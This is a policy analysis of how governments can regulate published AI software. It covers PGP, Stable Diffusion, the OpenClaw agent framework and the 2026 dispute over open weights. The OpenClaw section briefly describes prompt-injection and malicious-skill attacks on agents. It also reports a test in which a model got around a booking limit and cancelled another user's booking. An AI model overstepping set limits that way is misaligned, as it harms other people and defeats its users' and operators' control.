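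| Point of control | Knowledge | Definition | Responsible party | Correction or withdrawal | Political consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's next release | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Download sites | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud hosts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Businesses that use the model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chips | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People who cause harm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hosted model, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

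Adding up the rows would be misleading, because a high score for definition can't make up for a zero for withdrawal. Businesses score best overall, but rules for businesses don't apply to the attackers people fear most. But the powers can support one another. Evaluators who test a company's next model can warn cloud hosts what to look for, and inspectors can tell hospitals to replace a model with a known flaw.

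No government power over a published model scores more than 1 for correction or withdrawal. Even if download sites, hosts and businesses all cooperate, copies on private machines keep working. A government that considers even one such copy intolerable has to prevent the model's release, which requires having a law and competent testers in place beforehand.

The scores would differ for other kinds of software. Chip controls would score at least 1 for correction if the software were published training code. If an agent framework depends on a hosted model, the model's provider can block the framework's dangerous uses without changing the published code, but if the framework is connected to a downloaded model, it is as hard to stop as the model itself.

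## What happened when software was published first and regulated later?

Three programs show how governments have dealt with software that was already circulating: PGP, an encryption program from 1991; Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022; and OpenClaw, an agent framework that became popular in early 2026. PGP is the weakest example of software released before it was regulated, because the United States already restricted the export of such programs when it appeared. No one had written rules with Stable Diffusion or OpenClaw in mind before they were released.

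### PGP and the export rules

Philip Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that ordinary people could encrypt their email, making it readable only by the intended recipient. In *Why I Wrote PGP*, he defended privacy as a basic right and pointed out that someone might be discussing their taxes or writing to a dissident in a repressive country. According to Zimmermann's (2021) thirtieth-anniversary account, he gave the program to a couple of friends in June 1991, and it was on the internet by the next day.

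The US government disliked strong encryption because it knew the technology would make foreign messages harder to read. The law classed such programs as munitions, and exporting one without a licence was a felony, as the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted* explained. So PGP's capabilities were clear at release, which is seldom true of an AI model's.

Export controls did little to slow the spread of Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP. Reason's *Technology* (1994) reported that people in London and Moscow soon had copies. Volunteer engineers helped improve the program, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version in ten foreign languages, with what he called much better cryptography. Open release gave users a stronger product within fifteen months of the first version, much as Linus's law would predict.

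Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993, twenty months after the release. Prosecutors then convened a grand jury and subpoenaed his email records. The Internet Hall of Fame's account says the attention made PGP more desirable, and Zimmermann thought so too. In 1995 he arranged for MIT Press to publish the source code as a printed book and applied for a licence to export it. According to BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy*, if officials allowed the export, they could hardly prosecute someone for distributing the same text electronically, but if they refused, a court would probably overrule them and weaken the controls on all encryption. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

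Two other Americans challenged the export rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and a federal trial court agreed with him that source code was protected speech. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision in May 1999 in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). It then withdrew its ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its regulations before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the litigation went on until 2003.

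Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on the internet, but at the time he needed a licence to export such code to almost any country (Fromer, 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). A trial court ruled that source code was not expressive enough to count as speech. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. It left open whether national security might outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the trial court because the export rules had changed.

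Neither case gives AI developers a settled right to publish. The judges were also considering text that programmers write and read to exchange ideas. A training script fits that description well, but a file of billions of weights fits it poorly because nobody can read an idea in it. Still, no one can be sure how a court would rule.

The government loosened its controls on published encryption code in January 2000, eight and a half years after PGP's release. By then it had long been unable to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it, but it had kept some power over companies. Netscape, for example, gave customers abroad a version of its web browser with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion combinations, so a group of computers could try them all. Many ordinary users abroad therefore had weak encryption through most of the 1990s, while anyone who made the effort could get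 PGP.

It is uncertain how much PGP contributed to the change. The Internet Hall of Fame says officials rewrote the rules once it became "painfully obvious" that nobody could contain software the way they could contain rocket motors. But foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, and American software makers were complaining loudly about lost customers.

Many people now think the old export rule was a mistake, because the same mathematics protects bank payments, medical records and private messages. On that view, publication helped to defeat a bad rule that officials had been slow to abandon, and making encryption harder to regulate was a benefit. This supports open release, but the export controls would have failed in the same way if they had been good policy. Encryption is also mostly defensive. A criminal can hide messages with PGP but can't use it to break into a hospital's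 network, so Zimmermann risked less harm if he was wrong to publish it than a developer would by publishing a model with strong offensive skills.

### Stable Diffusion and sexual images

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. The company Stability AI published the model's weights in August 2022, and anyone with a good gaming computer could run it. It came with a separate filter against sexual images, which users could switch off. People had already been making fake sexual videos of celebrities for about five years, so fake sexual images were a predictable harm, but nobody could have known how large the problem would become.

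In November 2022 Stability AI released a second version of Stable Diffusion, trained on data from which it had filtered most sexual images. This correction came within three months of the first release, faster than any legislature could have required it, but it reached only the users who chose to switch. Many complained and kept using the first version.

People then built on Stable Diffusion and its successors for art, design, research and other purposes. Some made sexual images of real people and of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images of children and has them taken down, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 40 per cent in the title compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was nearly three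 times as high. The charity's service for children who want images of themselves removed had also received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered pictures, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

Better searching could account for part of the rise. The totals also count images without identifying the programs that produced them, so they can't show how much of the harm comes from open models.

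Adults are targets too. German researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). They found that 50 members were connected in some way to fake sexual images, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 had pages that linked their name to a tool for making such images.

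Many such tools are "nudifiers", websites that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that at least two leading sites send photographs to a model they label Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the labels are right, these sites no longer depend on Stable Diffusion and could keep operating even if every copy of it were recalled.

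### The laws that followed

Britain has gone furthest towards regulating the models themselves. According to InternetUA, British law makes it illegal to adapt a model for making sexual images of children or to share such a model, and someone who develops one can go to prison for up to five years. The law covers the specialised forks, though the police still have to find them, and it doesn't ban general image generators, which have many lawful uses. Britain and the United States also require websites to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues note that the EU has no such deadline.

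The EU acted later but more broadly. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed on a ban after worldwide outrage over fake nudes made with Grok, Elon Musk's hosted chatbot. The ban was added to a package of AI Act amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) reports that the law was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, more than four years after Stable Diffusion was released.

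It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make sexual images of children. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out when it applies:

- A provider breaks the law by offering a system intended for this purpose.
- A provider also breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards.
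- A user breaks it only by using a system in order to make such images.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for small companies the lower figure is the limit.

The law thus regulates providers and uses, but not the copies people already have. According to the explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban shouldn't stop developers from building models that are technically able to make or alter images. When somebody gets around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. This is fair to developers, who can't fix copies on other people's computers, but it makes the duty to correct weakest for open-source releases, which are the hardest to correct.

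Much may depend on what counts as a significant modification. If switching off a filter is too trivial to count, a filter like the one that came with Stable Diffusion would probably not be an adequate safeguard, and a developer would have to build protection into the model, for instance by cleaning the training data. If fine-tuning does count, a developer may not be responsible for what people later do to the model. In October, Shultz and colleagues wanted the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well, so they evidently doubted that it went far enough.

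On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still available in Germany and Italy. The only one that appeared to have closed came under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a co-author, Benjamin Shultz, tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six showed a nude version for free. The Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent such tools from spreading. Austria's Green party complained that the country had not even named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026).

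One day is too short to judge a law whose fines take months to impose. The early failure also has little to do with the fact that nobody can recall copies of a model, because the sites are hosted services. Their operators rely on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, which regulators know how to find. Open weights will matter more if enforcement starts to work, because an operator who loses a website can set up another with the same model, at little cost and without any AI company's permission.

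### OpenClaw

OpenClaw connects a language model to a person's files, messages and online accounts so it can carry out tasks for them. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it as Clawdbot in November 2025, and it took its present name in January 2026. By February it had about 120 times as many GitHub stars as OpenCog's AtomSpace, the sort of interest Goertzel and Pitt had hoped to attract. OpenClaw is also the closest of the three cases to what they proposed, because its users are discovering how the infrastructure behaves by running it.

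Security specialists knew before OpenClaw's release that an agent may obey instructions hidden in a web page or an email, and that such an attack is more serious if the agent can open private accounts. But nobody could test in advance how OpenClaw would behave with every model and add-on that people might attach to it, including models that didn't exist yet.

OpenClaw users faced security problems from several sources. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that criminals had put malware into the marketplace where users get "skills", add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. Waqas (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents*, described a configuration error in a related Nvidia product that could let a malicious website plant lasting instructions in an agent. OpenClaw's maintainers had not made that error,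 but it affected their users.

An agent can also do harm when nobody has attacked it. The security company Aikido tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw on a gym-booking task where members could book no more than seven days ahead. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) reports that the agent got around the limit in nine of ten runs, and in two of them cancelled another member's booking. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from just over half to nearly always. Outside a test, it would be hard to say who was responsible, because the gym's software let the booking through, the user asked for a result, Anthropic trained the model, and OpenClaw's developers gave it the means to act.

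ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 flaws: two serious, sixteen moderate and six minor. A recurring problem was that an agent's permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a task to the next. An agent on a long job might also keep using access that its owner had since revoked. The maintainers fixed everything that needed action. They announced the audit in September 2026, ten months after Steinberger first published the code.

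Version 2.0, released shortly before, was less reassuring. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), based on an article in The Register, reports that the release simplified installation and left the more complex settings for later. Its sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted code, was off by default, and it stored passwords and similar secrets unencrypted. Ease of use had also taken priority over security in the Model Context Protocol.

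OpenClaw remains popular. In November, Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, called it both very useful and a source of major security challenges. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* warns companies that employees may adopt it whether or not their security chiefs approve. Unapproved use weakens one of a regulator's better options, inspecting businesses, because a hospital can't test an agent that a clerk has installed without telling anyone.

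Governments have done much less about OpenClaw than in the other two cases. NIST's practices for agents that overstep their instructions are voluntary and apply to agents in general. No official can withdraw OpenClaw, but a government could act through the companies that host the models it uses, or require the marketplace to screen OpenClaw skills. Neither measure would affect people who run OpenClaw with a downloaded model and write their own skills.

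### The three cases compared

The table sets the cases against the five requirements of a regulator.

| Requirement | PGP | Stable Diffusion | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good from the start | Good about the kind of harm, poor about its scale | Poor at first, better after a year of outside testing |
| Legal definition | Workable, based on the strength of the encryption | Workable, because the EU ban defines the images | None that fits agent frameworks in particular |
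| Responsible party | A known author, whom prosecutors never charged | Website operators and users, many of them anonymous or abroad | Split among maintainers, model providers, add-on writers and users |
| Correction or withdrawal | Impossible for copies abroad | Sites can close, but old weights keep working | Fixes exist, but users have to install them |
| Political consent | Weakened as businesses came to need encryption | Strong | Largely untested |

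Openness helped most with learning about problems and correcting them in OpenClaw. Most of its users have a reason to install a fix, as PGP's users did, whereas people who used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images had a reason to avoid one. A regulator deciding how much to worry about copies that can't be recalled might therefore first ask whether the people likely to cause the harm would install a fix.

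The legal definition was less of an obstacle than Goertzel and Pitt feared. EU lawmakers could describe the pictures that nobody may make instead of defining a dangerous image generator. This approach works when the harm has a recognisable form. Agents can do harm in as many ways as people can, so a similar law for OpenClaw would need a long list of harms or would have to rely on existing laws, such as those against fraud and hacking.

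### How much can three cases prove?

These three cases are famous because something went wrong or ended up in court. Thousands of open programs, including Vis5D, have never needed a safety law, and a fair sample would consist mostly of such programs. The three cases can show that certain things happen, such as a correction failing to reach the copies that matter most, but not how often. They also involve different kinds of software from different decades, so it would be rash to conclude from them that regulators are getting faster or that source code is harder to control than weights.

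We also cannot observe what would have happened if Zimmermann, Stability AI and Steinberger had kept their work private. The closest substitute is to compare their releases with closed products.

Closed software has also produced fake sexual images, so openness alone is not to blame. Grok is a hosted product, and outrage over its images led directly to the EU ban. Its provider could have prevented them but did not act in time. DeepNude, a closed program, produced fake nudes in June 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but buyers already had working copies, and altered versions soon appeared online. For a regulator, the fact that DeepNude ran on users' own computers mattered more than whether its source code was public.

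Closed hosting made the response to Grok easier. Politicians had one company to blame and could expect it to change the product for everyone. They agreed on the ban in May, within months of the outrage, although nudifier sites had operated for years. Grok and its owner are famous, which may explain part of that speed, so the case is only moderate evidence that hosted products are quicker to regulate.

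The contrast is sharper for encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for cloud storage after the British government demanded access to data protected by it. No government could have done the same to PGP by pressuring Zimmermann. Whether that counts for or against open release depends on whether one thinks the demand was justified.

Closed agents can misbehave too. The model in Aikido's test was hosted, and AISI's agents attacked real organisations during a routine test in a government laboratory. Although open release did not create these problems, it let a very large number of people connect agents to their own accounts before an outside firm had audited the software. A company offering the same agent as a hosted service could have made the same mistake, but it could also have switched on the sandbox for all its customers in one update.

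## Does wide use build support for safety rules or resistance to them?

Open release also affects the politics of regulation, because it can create a large group of users before any law exists. Those users may support a law or fight it.

Wide use could build support for safety rules as people try the software and learn what it can do. Researchers could measure its dangers, officials could read the research, and voters and legislators could come to want particular rules. Hibbard hoped for something similar when he predicted that openness would make AI politics more cooperative. But wide use could also build resistance, because companies that build products on the free software and states that plan services around it would oppose later limits that threatened those products and services.

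Wide use can build both support for safety rules and resistance to them, but resistance is easier to organise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule would cost 300 companies $2 million each and save 300 million people $5 each. The public would gain $1.5 billion and the companies would lose $600 million. Yet every company would have a reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone would write to a legislator to save $5.

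### What have people learned from open software?

There is little evidence that open software, as opposed to hosted products, has made the public want safety rules. California passed SB 53 after ChatGPT became popular, and the EU banned nudifiers after the outrage over Grok. The House bill on shutting down dangerous models appeared amid alarm about an incident at OpenAI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* points out that no open weights were involved in that incident, which arose while OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills internally. Most people have encountered AI through a hosted chatbot, and those who use an open model inside another product may not know it.

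Officials have learned more from their own tests. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, asked a DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds. The model complied every time, while comparable American models refused nearly all such requests. An article in Just Security (2026) uses this result to argue for restricting Chinese models, so an official test of an open model did contribute to a call for rules. Openness made the test easier to run and repeat, but CAISI could also have counted refusals on a hosted model.

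In an earlier case, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, studied open weights in 2024 and advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict open weights yet. Models that had already been published informed this decision. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of NTIA's report, notes that leading laboratories had already used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models of similar ability. It also warns that open models could undercut American controls on chip exports.

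### The letter of 24 July 2026

Resistance to safety rules is better documented than support for them. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). By 20 July the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

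Four days later, 25 companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted on Microsoft's website. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

The signatories ask Washington to do four things:

- help start-ups and researchers get computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks
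- avoid "premature restrictions on open models"
- use targeted law against unlawful copying of closed models, without restricting distillation in general

They argue that open weights lower costs, free customers from dependence on a single provider and give defenders models as capable as the attackers'. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Yet they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A government that waits for a demonstrated harm will often be too late to recall the weights responsible. The signatories also don't explain what evidence would make a restriction timely rather than premature.

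None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Many stood to gain from open models. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs them, and Hugging Face distributes them. Later signatories included Uber, Spotify, Siemens and OpenClaw, so the opposition extended well beyond companies that make models.

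Commercial interest explains some signatures less well. Google and OpenAI signed later, although both sell closed models. On 22 July, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put OpenAI on the other side of the dispute.

Signing a letter takes little effort, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much each company depends on open models. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) urge policymakers to study how people use Chinese open models before acting. A regulator could ask companies which models they run and what replacing them would cost. None of the three main proposals in Congress bans open weights, though the letter may not be the reason.

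### Where Anthropic and Nvidia differ

Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. On 27 July it published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

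Amodei backed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

He agreed with much of the letter but rejected two of its claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample from biology was that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it could take years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

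| Company | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hosted and signed the letter | Rents out computing power and sells access to many developers' models |
| Nvidia | Signed, and said open models strengthen safety and "enable sovereignty" | Sells chips to run models of both kinds, and publishes open-weight models |
| OpenAI | Signed after the first 25 | Sells closed models, and publishes the weights of a few others |
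| Replit | Signed, and said a ban on Chinese models would set an awful precedent | Sells coding tools that rely on AI models |
| Anthropic | Did not sign; opposed a ban and asked for mandatory testing | Sells access to closed models that compete with free ones |

Nvidia and Anthropic both oppose blanket bans on open-weight models and want regulators to focus on specific risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). They disagree most about chips, since the first measure Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes would close a large market to Nvidia.

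Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in May, that its customers keep paying premium prices, and that it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Critics including David Sacks say that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei's exemption for weaker models partly addresses this concern, but a small company with a very capable model would still have to pay for tests that Anthropic can easily afford.

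### The veto of SB 1047

Open-source developers had already fought a California safety bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down.

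Open-source advocates objected that no developer could shut down copies on other people's computers, and that companies would stop publishing weights if they were held responsible for other people's modifications. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. Under another amendment, anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would be responsible for the result. Many opponents were still not satisfied, because the original developer would have had to guard against cheaper modifications, which can be enough to remove safeguards.

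Meta, which published the Llama models, opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in AI start-ups. But OpenAI, which was then selling closed models, also opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a model was used in high-risk settings. He didn't mention open source. Open-source objections led to changes in the bill's text and strengthened the opposition, but nobody can show that they caused the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement.

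### Concentration of power

Some opponents of limits have a principled argument. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, so a regulator who demanded such a guarantee would have to keep the full model inside a few companies and let everyone else use a restricted service. People inside those companies could study the model, fine-tune it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage would grow. Others would try to steal the model or spend about $100 million building their own. A licensing board that chose who could build such models might become the most powerful group in the world.

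Howard prefers to regulate how people use AI. People who do harm would be liable for it, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and, in some cases, pass safety checks first. He also wants better protection for dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

He identifies a fault in any rule that only stops publication, but a government can regulate private use as well, and the same reply applies to Hibbard's worry about a secretive elite. His case for leaving development alone is weaker. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful because models do harm only when somebody uses them. But publication lets everyone decide how to use the model, and anyone regulating its use then has to find the dangerous users one at a time. Securing DNA printers would help against one known danger, but not against a capability nobody had foreseen.

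Howard's argument also gives companies with a commercial interest in open models a public reason to oppose limits. The July letter contains a version of the argument, a warning against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers".

### National independence

Governments can come to depend on open models as companies do. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) that many governments see open weights as the most practical way to avoid being tied to one supplier, since they can run a model on their own computers, adapt it and keep sensitive data at home. In February 2026 delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration calling for "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms.

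The US government's order against Fable that June strengthened the argument. Lawfare reports that Z.AI advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that companies in any country could download and run on their own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not online access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use a hosted Chinese model, which its provider can withdraw, but could lose the chance to download a similar one. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, treats the draft as a possible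 shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now, and that a cut-off could be devastating for start-ups and research institutions abroad.

Open weights give a country only partial independence. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy that a Brazilian hospital already runs, but either might prevent the hospital from getting the next version. Lawfare compares China's free models with the subsidised telephone equipment China once supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power.

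A government with its own copy of a model can test it and set conditions for its use at home without a foreign company's help. But that government also has a strong reason to oppose any international limit on publishing weights.

### What Chinese releases do to other countries' rules

If the United States forbids its own companies to publish a dangerous model, Americans can still download an equivalent from China. The US export rule of January 2025 would have made this problem worse. As *The Open Weight Paradox* explains, it exempted published weights and also closed models less powerful than the strongest open one. Each stronger Chinese open release would therefore have reduced the number of American closed models subject to export controls.

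Rules on hosted services don't apply to downloaded models. Atlantic Council analysts note that Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app in 2025 because it unlawfully sent users' data to China, and that Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. A downloaded model sends nothing to China, which solves the privacy problem but leaves officials without the power they used against the app.

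Some American analysts conclude that Washington should restrict Chinese developers. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wants the government to enforce chip controls strictly and bar Chinese laboratories from using American cloud services. According to the Just Security article, Chinese models are also displacing American open-model developers.

Others conclude that the United States should publish safer models of its own. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants to make this a national priority. CNAS recommends that the government promote American open models abroad, but only those that have passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, gives another reason in *Two Loops* (2026), warning that without a global user base,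 the United States may lose the ability to set technical standards and norms for AI.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues for a safe harbour for open weights, meaning a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. If those steps included serious testing before release, developers would have a reason to support a safety rule they might otherwise fight.

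Chip controls mainly affect future models. Safer American models would help companies that just want a cheap model, but an attacker can still download the most dangerous one available. Safer American models could also make regulation easier to pass. A company that runs a Chinese model has little choice but to fight a ban if the alternative is an expensive hosted service. If a tested American model does the same job, the ban costs the company much less. A government that wants to restrict unsafe models would therefore benefit from making sure good substitutes exist first.

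The Chinese government also has reasons to limit what its companies publish. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging policy under which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. They attribute Beijing's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power, which publishing models helps offset. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, fear of dissidents probably wouldn't prompt a clampdown, because the state already tightly controls the domestic internet.

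If Beijing adopts such a policy, American developers will find it harder to argue that China will publish an equivalent model anyway. Amodei thinks Beijing might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, since these weapons would threaten China too. But a Chinese security review may be designed to keep valuable technology from rivals, not to check whether a model is safe. Reviewers with that aim could approve a model that is dangerous but no longer commercially valuable.
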